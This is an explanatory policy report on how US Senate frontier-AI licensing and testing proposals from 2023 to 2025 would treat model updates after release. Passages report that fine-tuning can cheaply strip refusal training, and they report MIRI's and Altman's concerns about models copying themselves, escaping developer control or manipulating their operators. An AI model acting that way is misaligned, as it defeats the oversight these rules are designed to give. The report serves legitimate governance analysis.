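# How US Senate frontier AI frameworks of 2023 to 2025 would handle model updates

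## Model updates and the four ways an approval rule can treat them

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a developer produces by training on text and other data. Developers usually keep changing a model once people outside the company are using it. They train it further, adjust the filters around it, connect it to new software and open it to more customers. An update is any such change to the model or the product around it after the first version is released.

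Between 2023 and 2025, US senators proposed four frameworks under which the federal government would license, review or test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, around their release. None of the four contains a rule on updates. Each text's definitions of what the government approves and what counts as release determine whether a changed version would need a new licence, a notice, new tests or nothing, though in places they leave the question open. The latest of the four uses the word "update" only for a plan that the Department of Energy would revise each year and send to Congress.

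### The four texts

In September 2023 the leaders of the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, announced a one-page licensing framework. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of that year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). In April 2024 Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King set out their own framework in a letter to colleagues, which Senator Reed's office (2024) published. It dealt only with extreme risks, namely help with biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. That December the same four senators and Maggie Hassan turned it into a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), or the Romney bill for short. In September 2025 Hawley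 and Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy.

| Text | Date | Sponsors | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework | 8 September 2023 | Blumenthal (D), Hawley (R) | Statement of principles, no legal force |
| Romney framework | 16 April 2024 | Romney (R), Reed (D), Moran (R), King (I) | Basis of the Romney bill |
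| Romney bill (S. 5616) | 19 December 2024 | The same four and Hassan (D) | Sent to the Commerce Committee; lapsed in January 2025 |
| Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | 29 September 2025 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D); Blackburn (R) from March 2026 | Sent to the Commerce Committee; no floor vote by mid-September 2026 |

The Romney bill lapsed after about two weeks, because a bill that has not passed lapses when the Congress that received it ends. The Risk Evaluation Act has lasted longer, and Marsha Blackburn, who sits on the committee that holds it, cosponsored it in March 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026). In September 2026, Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote, citing swarms of AI agents that had hacked into public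 websites. Their prospects were poor, as several bipartisan AI safety bills still lacked the support to reach the floor, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The Risk Evaluation Act will also lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

Licensing is still under consideration. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a new Senate bill, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Any such bill raises the question of how to treat the model's second version.

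### How a released model changes

The problem was already in the policy literature when the senators began. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper whose authors came from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, called changes of this sort "post-deployment enhancements" and warned that they can produce jumps in capability that nobody has accounted for. The changes that matter for an approval rule are these:

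- Further training, which gives the model new weights. A developer trains a released model for another month on newer data and offers the result under the old name.
- Fine-tuning, which also alters the weights but usually takes far less computing. A developer, or a customer using the developer's service, trains a language model on a labelled collection of propaganda so that it gets better at spotting propaganda.
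- Changed safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters and access rules that keep a model from helping with dangerous tasks. A developer loosens a filter that had been blocking ordinary questions from virologists.
- A changed system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. The developer adds a line telling the model to work through problems step by step.
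- New tools. The developer connects the model to a search engine.
- Wider access. A model that only vetted customers could use goes to the general public, or the developer posts the weights for anyone to download.
- A smaller model trained from a larger one. In 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMa, a model from Meta, on the outputs of an OpenAI model, and called the result Alpaca. A developer can do the same with its own flagship and sell the product as a cheaper version.

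Further training and fine-tuning change a model's weights, and a model trained from another has its own weights. Changing the system prompt, adding a tool or adding customers leaves the weights unchanged. Some safeguards, such as refusal training, change the weights, while others, such as filters, sit outside the model. Distinguishing updates by whether they change the weights is attractive for a law about "models" because it is easy to check whether two weight files match.

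Risk does not depend simply on whether the weights change, though. Anderljung and colleagues cite research in which a model with a few simple tools and a handful of examples performed much better than an unaided one. Telling a model to reason step by step also improves its problem-solving without retraining. New weights, however, may do little more than fix the model's tone.

A rule that applies only when the developer changes a model also misses the abilities and faults that users keep finding in unchanged models. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, one user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Anderljung and colleagues therefore proposed that developers reassess the risks and revise the safeguards when significant information about a model's capabilities emerges after release, whether or not the model has been updated.

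### Relicensing, notification, re-evaluation or nothing

Suppose a developer has government approval for a model and now wants to connect it to a search engine. An approval rule can treat that change in four ways.

Relicensing means that the developer must obtain new permission before releasing a changed version. It must wait for a decision, which may be a refusal. The wait applies even to changes that make the model safer, such as a patch for a filter that users have learned to bypass.

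Under notification, the developer must tell the government about the change but does not need a reply, so the search tool can go live the same afternoon. The government gets a record of what is in use and can act later if another provision allows it.

Re-evaluation means testing the changed version again. The tests may be run by the developer, as the Romney bill provides for tests before a release, or by a government programme like the one in the Risk Evaluation Act. A duty to test does not by itself determine whether the developer must withhold the product until the results are in, or what happens if they are bad.

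Finally, an approval rule can attach no duty to the update itself. The developer may still have general duties that apply whether or not the model changes, such as protecting the weights from theft.

Real procedures mix these approaches. For a release, the Romney bill requires the developer to run an evaluation and send written notice with the findings. A Commerce Department official may then open a review, which must end within 90 days, and may prohibit the release. Whether such a procedure works as a notice or a licence depends largely on whether the developer may release the model while the review is open. A rule against doing so is a standstill, and adding one to a notice requirement makes it close to a licence.

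### The drafting choices that select among them

None of the four texts specifies how to treat updates, so the outcome depends on three choices that their drafters made for other reasons. One is whether the government approves the developer or the model. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework, a single page from Senator Blumenthal's office, would mainly license companies. Those developing sophisticated general-purpose models would register with an oversight body and maintain certain safety programmes. A company licence would stay valid when a model changes. But companies would also register information about their models, and an update could make that information out of date.

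Under the Romney framework, approval applies to a specific model. Evaluators would judge whether a frontier model has sufficient safeguards, and its licence would determine how widely the developer could share it. The framework offers no test for whether an updated version is still the model that was licensed.

Drafters also have to choose the event that triggers a duty, which could be the start of training, the release, a modification or the discovery of new information. The Romney framework uses two of these, requiring notice before training runs and a licence before release. A training trigger can cover new weights but never a new system prompt. A release trigger covers whatever the definition of release covers, and both bills define "deploy" in nearly the same words, as an action to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access" to a covered model or system outside the developer's custody.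 Giving customers new weights fits that definition fairly well, since they get access to something they did not have, but adding a tool to a model they already use fits badly. Both readings are inferences, because neither bill states whether a developer deploys a model only once or again with each version.

An approval rule triggered by modification would address updates directly, but it would have to define how large a change must be. The Risk Evaluation Act comes close to such a rule. Its definition of a developer includes a person who "substantially modifies" an advanced AI system, but this only identifies who has duties and does not make them start again after each modification. The bill also does not define "substantially". The Romney bill likewise counts a person who fine-tunes a covered model as a developer, so a customer who fine-tunes one might acquire duties the original developer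 has already met.

The last choice is whether the duty ends at release. In the Romney bill, the evaluation, notice and review all come before deployment. The Blumenthal-Hawley licence would depend on "maintaining" programmes for risk management, testing and incident reporting, which implies a duty that lasts as long as the licence. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, a developer must hand over code, training data or weights whenever the Secretary of Energy requests them, with no cutoff at release. A continuing duty can cover updates without mentioning them, because the developer must stay in compliance as the product changes.

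Together, these choices tend to produce different defaults. If the approval covers the company and its duties continue after release, the company can probably release a new version without filing anything, and the government learns of it through an audit, an incident report or a request for documents. If the approval covers the model and the duties end at release, a changed version either counts as a new model and goes through the whole procedure again, or counts as the old one and requires nothing. Graduated treatment, with a notice for a small change and tests for a large one, has to be written into the rule. In three of the texts, none of this applies to a version below the computing threshold of 10^26 operations.

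### Reading silence in a framework and in a bill

A framework is a statement of principles in which sponsors tell other legislators and the public what they would like a law to do. It is written with "should" and "would", and no court could apply it. The sponsors of both frameworks presented them that way. Senator Blumenthal's office (2023) called the contents "a solid starting point", and the Romney letter described itself as an attempt to start a dialogue. If such a document doesn't mention updates, its sponsors had either not decided how to treat them or not thought the matter worth the space. The omission doesn't show that they meant to exempt updates, nor does the word "release" imply a duty to relicense.

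An introduced bill is the first version of a proposed law. Congress can amend it before passing it, but its definitions, duties and penalties are already in legal wording and would bind people if it passed unchanged. If a bill doesn't mention updates, whether its duties cover them depends on its definitions. A duty that depends on deployment does not apply to an update that falls outside the definition of "deploy", whatever the sponsors intended. Both bills include fines of $1 million a day, so a developer's lawyers would study that definition closely.

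Officials could fill some of the gap. The Romney bill would give the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI safety a year to issue regulations implementing the sections on evaluation and review. Within the limits of the statute's wording, those regulations might well specify which new versions need a fresh notice. The Risk Evaluation Act has no such general rulemaking clause, but it requires developers to "participate in the program". The Department of Energy would design that programme, so the terms of participation could cover later versions.

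Sponsors' summaries are a poor guide to what either bill leaves unstated. Senator Hawley's office described the Risk Evaluation Act as requiring developers to submit product information to the department before deploying their technology, but the bill requires them to provide materials "on request". The two wordings would place different obligations on a developer that has a new version but has not received a request.

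## September 2023: the Blumenthal-Hawley licensing framework

The licensing proposal that Blumenthal and Hawley announced in September 2023 is a single paragraph of five sentences. The senators did not specify what a licence would permit its holder to do, so it is unclear whether a licence would cover a company or a particular model, and therefore how updates would be treated. The wording supports both readings, though it fits a company licence somewhat better.

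### The licensing paragraph

The framework's opening sentence, in the copy that Senator Blumenthal's office published, would require two groups of companies to register with an independent oversight body. The first group develops "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, and the second develops models "used in high-risk situations", such as facial recognition. Because the second group is defined by use, a company could enter it without changing its model, for instance if customers began using its ordinary image model to identify faces.

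The framework's licensing requirements would include "the registration of information about AI models" and would "be conditioned on developers maintaining" programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting. The senators presumably meant that a developer must maintain all four programmes to hold a licence, although the text attaches the condition to the requirements rather than to the licence. They did not specify what information companies would register, what an adequate programme would contain, or who would judge it.

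The oversight body would have authority to audit "companies seeking licenses" and to cooperate with other enforcers, possibly including state attorneys general. Its staff would work under strict conflict-of-interest rules. It would also report on technological developments and on economic effects such as job losses, but this duty concerns the AI field as a whole and would not require the body to track changes to any particular model.

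### A licence for the company or for each model

The main evidence that the licence would apply to companies is the paragraph's wording, in which companies register, developers maintain the programmes, and the oversight body audits companies. Blumenthal also described the plan as "a licensing regime for companies that are engaged in high-risk AI development" at his subcommittee's hearing on it on 12 September, four days after the announcement (transcript in Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2025).

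If the company holds the licence, an update needs no new one, but it should still pass through the programmes the company has promised to maintain. Suppose a developer trains its released model for another month on newer text. The new text would come under data governance, the new abilities under risk management, and the new version under pre-deployment testing. The testing step is the least certain, because the senators did not define deployment. If deployment means only a model's first release, the developer could maintain a testing programme and never apply it to updates of a product already on the market. A duty to "maintain" a testing programme suggests repeated use, so it is more natural to count each version as a deployment, though a company that wants to release an update quickly would have good reason to prefer the narrower meaning.

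The framework may require a separate licence for each model. It calls for the registration of information about models, the senators gave GPT-4 as their example, and a developer can only carry out pre-deployment testing on a particular model. The phrase "companies seeking licenses" is compatible with this reading, since a drug company also seeks separate approval for each drug. If every model needs its own licence, someone has to decide whether a changed version is still the licensed model. If it isn't, the developer needs a new entry in the register and probably a new licence.

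A mixture of the two readings may fit the wording best, with the company holding the licence and its models listed in a register. After an update, the developer would at most have to send the oversight body a correction to the register, which amounts to notification. This duty is inferred, because the senators asked for registration but did not mention corrections.

At the September hearing, Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, asked Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, whether the licence would be for training a model, selling access to it or deploying it, and then, "Who is the licensed entity?" Smith thought the answer might vary but said that it should mostly be a licence to deploy. Ossoff asked whether Microsoft would need a licence to put a GPT model into its Office software, or whether the model would need one before its developer could offer it to Microsoft. Smith chose the latter.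 He said that the Federal Aviation Administration certifies that a new Boeing plane is safe before United Airlines can fly it, and he imagined a future "GPT-12" going through something similar.

Smith described a licence for a model, but he was also endorsing the framework, which its co-author had presented earlier that afternoon as a licence for companies. Nobody remarked on the difference, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript. The aviation comparison doesn't settle how updates would be treated either, because GPT-12 with a month of extra training could be compared to a new plane or to the same plane after maintenance.

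Outside commentators were divided in a similar way. *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the plan, mostly treats the plan as a way to license models. Companies would apply, but the group wrote of AI systems receiving licences, and it wanted officials to examine each model's safeguards, security and dangerous capabilities. It also proposed a "fast-track" form for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as those for fraud detection. A similar form would suit minor updates to licensed models, but the group did not suggest one.

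CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, quoted its executive director on the possible need for an agency "to license AI software", and in the next sentence discussed how to license firms. Lawyers tended to describe the company as the licence holder. The law firm Crowell & Moring told its clients in *Oversight of AI* (2023) that companies would register and "pursue a license", submitting information on their models as part of the process. Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington & Burling, also said companies would register and supply model information. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, summarises the plan as a licensing regime for AI developers in its entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023).

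The company licence therefore has slightly more support. The lawyers' summaries follow the senators' phrasing closely, so they are weak evidence of what it means. None of these commentators discussed what a developer would do with the second version of a model.

### Terms the senators left out

The framework has no provisions on how long a licence lasts, how the holder renews it, which changes require an amendment or when the regulator may suspend it, all of which a working licensing law would need to settle. It also does not define "new model".

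Each gap affects how the framework would handle updates. If a company licence expired every year, the oversight body could review the year's changes before renewing it, but if it never expired, a developer could replace every model it sold without applying again. An amendment clause could have distinguished small changes from large ones. Without a definition of a new model, a developer under a model licence could avoid a new application by keeping the old name, and an official could demand one after a trivial change.

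The lack of any power to suspend or revoke a licence is harder to explain, because the subcommittee had discussed such a power four months earlier. At the hearing on 16 May, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, called for an agency that issues licences and can take them away, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed. When another senator asked for specific reforms, Altman first proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence.

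Without such a power, "maintaining" is a weak condition. A company might obtain its licence, let its testing programme lapse and release updates untested. The framework names no penalty for the lapse. A separate section on liability would let the oversight body and private individuals pursue companies whose models breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other legally recognised harms. This liability would apply equally to original and updated models, but only after harm had occurred.

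The wording on audits leaves a similar gap. Read literally, it would let the oversight body audit a company while its application was pending but not after granting the licence, which is when updates happen. The gap is serious if the licence covers the company as a whole, because the company's own testing programme would be the main check on an update and the body could not inspect it. It matters less if each model needs its own licence, since a developer that keeps releasing models would nearly always be applying for another one. Periodic renewal would also make licence holders applicants again.

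Blumenthal and Hawley probably did not intend the literal result, since it makes little sense to require a company to maintain four programmes and then forbid anyone to check on them. A bill could have fixed the problem by adding "or holding" after "seeking". But the framework does not state a power to audit licence holders, so readers have to infer it.

Blumenthal told the September hearing that the senators had "no pride of authorship", and Smith said the framework deliberately left some questions unanswered.

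### What incident reports and the public database would reveal

Some information about updates would become available afterwards. Licence holders would have to run a programme for reporting adverse incidents, and the oversight body would set up a public database of "A.I. model and system information", including significant incidents and failures that cause harm.

Suppose a developer loosens a filter for virologists, and someone then uses the model to get dangerous help. If the developer finds out, its reporting programme should produce a report. The incident could then appear in the database, where researchers might connect it with the change to the filter. They would need to know which version was running and when the developer had altered it, but Senator Blumenthal's office published no list of what a report should contain.

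An update that made a model much more capable without causing a known incident would not appear in the reports. Near misses might not appear either, since the database is meant for "significant" incidents and actual harms. Incident reports are a good way for officials to learn that an update went wrong, but not that a developer is about to release one.

The framework doesn't mention keeping the rest of the database current. If developers had to do so, each change to their models and systems would produce a new entry, and the database would serve as a public notice of updates. Those updates might even include new tools and filters, since the database covers systems as well as models.

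The framework's transparency section raises the same difficulty. Developers would have to disclose essential facts about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and an update can make any of these disclosures untrue. They would also have to give independent researchers access to the data needed to evaluate a model's performance. This is one of the more promising provisions for catching an unannounced update, because researchers who still had access after release could repeat their tests and notice that the model had changed. But the framework again doesn't specify whether access would continue.

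### Testimony about models already in use

The subcommittee held three hearings on AI oversight between May and September 2023, and witnesses often discussed what happens after a model is released. But in the oral testimony of 16 May and 12 September, no senator or witness addressed whether a developer would need a new licence for an updated model.

In May, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, came closest to addressing model updates. He wanted a safety review before any widespread deployment, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs, and then an agency to monitor products in use, "with authority to call things back". His example of why the first review would not be enough was OpenAI's release of plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other software, soon after it released GPT-4. According to Marcus, the plugins quickly led outsiders to build Auto-GPT, a program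 with direct access to the internet and the ability to write source code. Marcus thought an external agency should require reassurance about cybersecurity before anyone released such a product.

A licence for GPT-4 alone would not have covered the plugins or Auto-GPT. Marcus proposed reviewing the new product, and he did not discuss whether GPT-4's own approval should lapse.

He also suggested that the number of users should matter. He was concerned about products reaching something like 100 million people without external review, and pointed out that a release to one million or ten million might expose problems while there was still time to act. Under a rule based on this idea, opening an unchanged model to many more people could trigger a review.

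Most of the safeguards Altman described came before release. He said OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4, and he proposed that models pass specific tests before deployment, such as whether they can copy themselves and escape a developer's control. Independent experts would audit compliance. But in the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, he also assumed that systems would keep changing after release. He said OpenAI released systems while they were still fairly weak to learn from their use, and sometimes had to pull features back or add limits. He did not explain how a licence would accommodate those changes. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who preferred to regulate particular uses of AI, described continuous monitoring of a model's behaviour and performance over its life cycle as a task for companies.

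The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023) lists the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as witnesses at the subcommittee's 25 July hearing. The framework followed about six weeks later.

The most useful exchange on updates came during a September argument about children. Hawley reminded Smith that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had urged a New York Times journalist to leave his wife. Smith replied that only 20,000 people had access at the time, that the journalist had spent two hours trying to break the system, and that Microsoft had fixed the problem the next day. He said the industry was able and willing "to fix things in hours and days". Hawley objected that these were repairs after the fact and that he did not want children to be "your guinea pig". Smith answered that he was not asking for trust, and that this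 was why there should be a licensing obligation.

The two halves of Smith's answer are hard to reconcile. If each changed version needed a new licence, Microsoft could not have repaired the chatbot overnight unless the law had an exception for urgent fixes. If the existing licence covered later changes, Microsoft could have made the repair, but it could also have made the chatbot worse, and Hawley would again have to trust the company. Marcus had argued in May that Microsoft should have temporarily withdrawn the chatbot. An oversight body with a recall power could have ordered that without approving every repair, but the framework does not include a recall power.

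William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, favored regulating how models are used. He noted that even a very large model fits on a USB drive and that people can train one anywhere, so governments can regulate deployment more effectively than creation. In his view, the risk depends on the application, and a model that determines a medical procedure needs much closer control than one that adjusts a building's temperature. Under that approach, a developer might retrain the temperature model freely but would take on new duties if it moved the same model, unchanged, into a hospital. The framework's category of models used in high-risk situations follows some of the same logic.

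Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, doubted that procedures of this kind would achieve much on their own. He told the senators that audits, assessments and certifications were necessary "half measures" that companies tend to turn into box-checking. Crowell & Moring reported that he also counted controls applied after deployment as half measures. This is a problem for a company licence, because updates would depend on programmes that the company runs itself. A developer could put every new version through all four programmes and still release whatever it had planned. Hartzog wanted substantive duties and some outright bans, which would apply to a model however often its developer changed it.

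Blumenthal offered the closest thing to a precedent for re-approval. Discussing international cooperation, he recalled that after the Boeing 737 MAX crashed, the plane had to be redone in many respects, and airlines around the world looked to the United States for the redesign "and then approval". He did not apply the example to AI models. Applied that way, it would support requiring new approval after a major redesign that follows a known failure, a much narrower rule than relicensing every update.

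He had also given a reason in May to be wary of the broader rule. He warned that the companies' scientists would "run circles around" an agency without enough money and scientific expertise. Having to approve every changed version of every licensed model would add greatly to that agency's work.

### No licensing bill

The framework does not appear to have become a licensing bill. CSET cited news reports that a bill was coming, but AGORA's entry, based on a copy collected in September 2024, still listed the one-page document as proposed and not enacted. The two senators' later bill, the Risk Evaluation Act, would set up a testing programme instead of a licensing body.

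## April 2024: the Romney-Reed-Moran-King framework

The framework that Romney, Reed, Moran and King published in April 2024 attaches the licence to a model, a point the Blumenthal-Hawley framework had left unclear. Of the four texts, this one can most naturally be read as requiring a new licence for a changed model. But the senators never confirmed that reading, and a developer would have some good arguments against it.

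### A notice before training and a licence before release

The plan is less than two pages long and was attached to a letter to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group. It would cover only future models trained with more than 10^26 operations that are either general-purpose or meant for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear work. An oversight entity, which might be a new agency, an existing department or a body drawn from several departments, would oversee each model at two checkpoints.

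At the first checkpoint, developers would notify the entity "when developing a frontier model and prior to initiating training runs", and nothing suggests that they would have to wait for a reply. During development, they would have to build in safeguards against misuse and follow cybersecurity standards to prevent the model from being leaked or stolen. At the second checkpoint, they would have to "undergo evaluation" and get a licence from the entity "prior to release", so they would have to wait for a decision.

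The licence would apply to a model rather than a company, although that sentence alone could describe either. The next one limits the evaluation to whether "the frontier model has incorporated sufficient safeguards", and the senators then gave examples of models that "could be licensed" for different kinds of release. A company with two frontier models would need two licences and might get different terms for each.

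A separate provision on hardware would give officials a partial view of updates. Companies that sell or rent out large amounts of computing hardware for AI would report large purchases or heavy use. If a developer rented a data centre to train a released model for another month, officials might learn of it from the owner's report. If the developer owned its chips, officials might have only the seller's report of the original purchase. They would not learn of a new filter or system prompt from these reports, since neither takes much computing.

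### When a changed model needs a new licence

The case for relicensing is that the evaluators approved the safeguards of one version. If the developer later loosens the filter that blocked virologists' questions, the licence rests on a finding that may no longer be true. The developer would have needed an evaluation to launch with the looser filter, so it would be odd if it could avoid one by launching with the strict filter and loosening it a week later.

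The developer's best reply is that it needs a licence "prior to release" and has already released the model. On this view, a model needs a licence only once. A weaker argument is that the senators would have covered amending, renewing or revoking a licence if they expected licensed models to keep changing. The outline omits much else, including any penalty for releasing a model without a licence. On the day the senators' letter came out, KSL's *Mitt Romney, senators release proposal to limit potential risk of artificial intelligence* noted that it "contains few specifics".

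Even if every new model needs a licence, the framework offers no test for when a changed model counts as new. If the test were whether the weights had changed, a day of fine-tuning to make the model more polite would require a new licence, but switching off a filter would not, even though the evaluation covers safeguards. A test of whether the change could have altered the evaluators' conclusion would best fit the licence's purpose. However, someone would have to examine each change to find out whether it needs an evaluation, and the senators did not assign that job to anyone.

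### Fine-tuning as a "training run"

The notice requirement depends on the term "training run", which the senators also left undefined. The term could include fine-tuning or mean only the original, very large run, and the plural "runs" fits either meaning. If it includes fine-tuning, the developer of a frontier model would send a notice each time it fine-tuned the model, and officials would hear of most changes to the weights before customers got them. If it means only the original run, officials would rarely hear of an update this way.

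A rule that the Commerce Department proposed five months later shows how much the definition matters (Federal Register, 2024). The department defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power" and included fine-tuning. But it would have required notice only of runs that themselves used more than 10^26 operations, which fine-tuning seldom approaches. The framework applies that threshold to the model and sets no minimum size for the run. If Congress had combined the framework's notice requirement with the department's definition, developers would have had to give notice of even a few hours of fine-tuning on a frontier model.

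The department's proposal also set a regular schedule for reports. A company that had reported once would report again every quarter, and could stop only after seven quarters in a row with nothing new. A similar schedule would have suited the framework, because officials would have learned of changes without anyone having to decide which changes amounted to a new model.

It is also unclear who would send the notice when a customer does the fine-tuning. The senators placed the duty on "developers" but did not specify whether that term includes a business that adapts someone else's model.

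### Licence tiers and wider access

The licence would come in tiers that determine "how widely the frontier model could be shared". In the senators' examples, a low-risk model could get a licence for open-source release, while a riskier one might be licensed only for vetted customers or "limited public use".

Suppose a developer has a licence to offer a model to vetted vaccine researchers and now wants to sell it to everyone. The model has not changed, but the licence does not allow the sale, so the developer would need a new licence or a change to the old one. This too is an inference, because the senators did not describe how a model would move between tiers, but it is a strong one, since a limit on sharing would be pointless if the developer could lift it alone. The framework is therefore clearer about offering an unchanged model to more people than about updating a model for its existing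 users.

How often this would happen depends partly on what "limited public use" means. If it caps the number of users, a product that became popular could exceed the limits of its licence without any decision by the developer. This would resemble Gary Marcus's suggestion, at the May 2023 hearing, that reaching a very large audience should require outside review. If the phrase instead means that the public may use the model on the developer's servers but not download it, growth in users would not affect the licence.

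An update can also make a model too risky for its tier. Suppose a developer has a licence for public use, then trains the model further on biology papers. The model can now correct mistakes in laboratory work that it previously could not. Evaluators might have reserved that version for vetted customers, but the framework does not require the developer to tell them about it. The closest provision is that developers "could be required to report" on the steps they have taken to reduce the four risks and secure the model, so Congress would decide whether to require even this. The reports would cover protective measures, so they might not mention a gain in ability. Since the provision is in the framework's section on development, the reporting might also stop at release.

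Mistakes would be hardest to correct in the open-source tier, because once a developer has posted a model's weights, other people have copies. Moving the model to a stricter tier would then affect only what the developer does next.

### What the senators promised to re-evaluate

The press coverage could easily suggest that the government would periodically recheck licensed models. In June 2024, Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* quoted the senators as promising that "safeguards would be reevaluated on a recurring basis". The quotation comes from the press release issued with the letter, the Office of Senator Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The framework uses "safeguards" for the protections that developers build into a model, so the promise sounds like a periodic test of those protections.

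The letter uses "requirements" where the press release uses "safeguards". In the version that Senator Reed's office published, an agency would oversee "these proposed requirements", and "such requirements would be reevaluated" as officials learned more about the threats and the technology. The framework also provides for regular review of the 10^26 threshold, and the oversight entity would report to Congress on new risks so that the framework "remains appropriate as technology advances". These reviews all concern the rules, so none of them would subject a released model to a second evaluation, even if its developer changed it every month.

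A review of the rules might still affect models already on the market. If officials decided the existing safeguards were too weak, they could require every licence holder to meet a stricter standard, or apply it only to new licence applications. The framework does not specify which they should do.

### The limit to four risks

The evaluation would consider only safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. An update that made a model better at writing scam letters, more biased or more likely to reveal personal data would therefore not affect its licence. The senators mention disinformation, fraud, bias and privacy at the start of their letter but leave them to other proposals.

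This limit excludes fewer updates than it may seem to. Developers often train models to write better code, and a model that is better at finding bugs for a programmer may also be better at finding them for a hacker. It also isn't always obvious beforehand which updates affect the four risks. The developer in the earlier example may have added biology papers to help students with their homework. An evaluator would know from the limit which results matter, but somebody would still have to run tests, or at least make an informed guess, to know whether an update had changed them.

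### MIRI on fine-tuning and the timing of evaluation

The senators asked for comments by 17 May. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI smarter than humans, sent Romney's office a five-page response that day. The response called the framework "an excellent first step" and recommended several changes, including a compute threshold that falls over time. Two of its other points apply directly to model updates, though MIRI did not present them that way.

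MIRI warned that more fine-tuning can "quickly and cheaply" undo refusal training. The size of an update is therefore a poor guide to its importance. A rule that exempted small updates would exempt even a very small amount of training that removed the safeguard the model needed to get its licence.

MIRI concluded that if a developer plans to publish a model's weights, evaluators should treat the model as though it had no safety fine-tuning. They would then not need to reassess it if someone later removed its refusals, although they might if someone taught it something new. Similarly, the Commerce Department's proposal defined covered models to include those that someone could easily modify to be dangerous, a definition taken from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The senators took their computing threshold from the same order but asked only whether a model's safeguards were sufficient.

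For models that stay on the developer's servers, MIRI preferred monitoring what users type and what the model answers, though it admitted that this is imperfect. If evaluators relied on this monitoring when they granted a licence, the licence would have to cover it too. Otherwise, the developer could stop monitoring the day after release.

Second, MIRI wanted evaluations during development as well as before deployment, because it was worried about models that act on their own in harmful ways, for instance by copying themselves to another computer or manipulating the people who run them. A model could do this during training or while only the company's staff were using it, and so could an updated version. A developer might use a further-trained version internally for months before selling it, and a licence required "prior to release" would not apply in that time. MIRI's regular tests "from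 the training stage onward" would catch that version early. They would also make it less important to decide whether it counted as a new model, because the next test would be due either way.

MIRI also asked the senators to make this kind of autonomy a risk that evaluators must consider. This would extend the framework to updates it does not now cover, such as new tools that let a model work for hours without supervision. MIRI cautioned that researchers do not yet know how to tell whether a test has revealed everything a model can do, which is a reason to doubt any licence based on a single evaluation.

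### Other responses

Most other public comments were about whether to license models at all. In PYMNTS's *Proposed Federal AI Oversight Plan Faces Hurdles, Experts Say*, Nicholas Reese of New York University said the main difficulty would be defining which kinds of AI and which uses the plan covered. He also warned that a new agency would add a layer of approval for the military and intelligence services. If each changed version needed a licence, they would need that approval again for every update.

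IBM opposed licensing and told reporters that courts should hold developers and users liable for the harm they cause. Liability is easier to apply to updates than licensing, because a court can decide whether a product caused harm without deciding whether it was a new model. But liability applies only after harm has occurred, and the senators were trying to prevent attacks with weapons of mass destruction.

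The letter's recipients did not adopt the licensing proposal. In May 2024 the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published a roadmap that asked Senate committees to work out when the law should require an evaluation before deployment, and to study the choices between closed and open release. It also wanted the rules to "allow for regular updates", which again meant changes to the rules. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, feared that leaving so much to committees would cause delay. It recommended licences for the most advanced systems and "post-deployment monitoring". The Romney framework lacks such monitoring, which could have alerted officials to a model that had outgrown its tier.

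A year later, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) raised a more basic objection to licensing models, arguing that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Under such a law, nobody would need to decide whether an update had produced a new model, but officials would still need a way to find out what the developer had changed.

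Romney told Roll Call in June 2024 that Congress was unlikely to pass the proposal that year "because we move as slow as molasses". The senators spent the following months turning it into the Romney bill, as Romney recounted in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office.

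## December 2024: the notice and review procedure of the Romney bill

The Romney bill replaced the April framework's licence with a notice, so a developer could release a model unless an official prohibited it. The bill also dropped the framework's pre-training notice, so a developer would give notice about a particular model only when it wanted to release it.

Whether an update requires a new evaluation and notice depends on whether the developer is deploying a covered model again or the result is still the model already deployed. The bill's wording gives some support to both readings. Developers would want an altered model to count as the same model if the original had been released successfully, but as a new one if the original had been prohibited.

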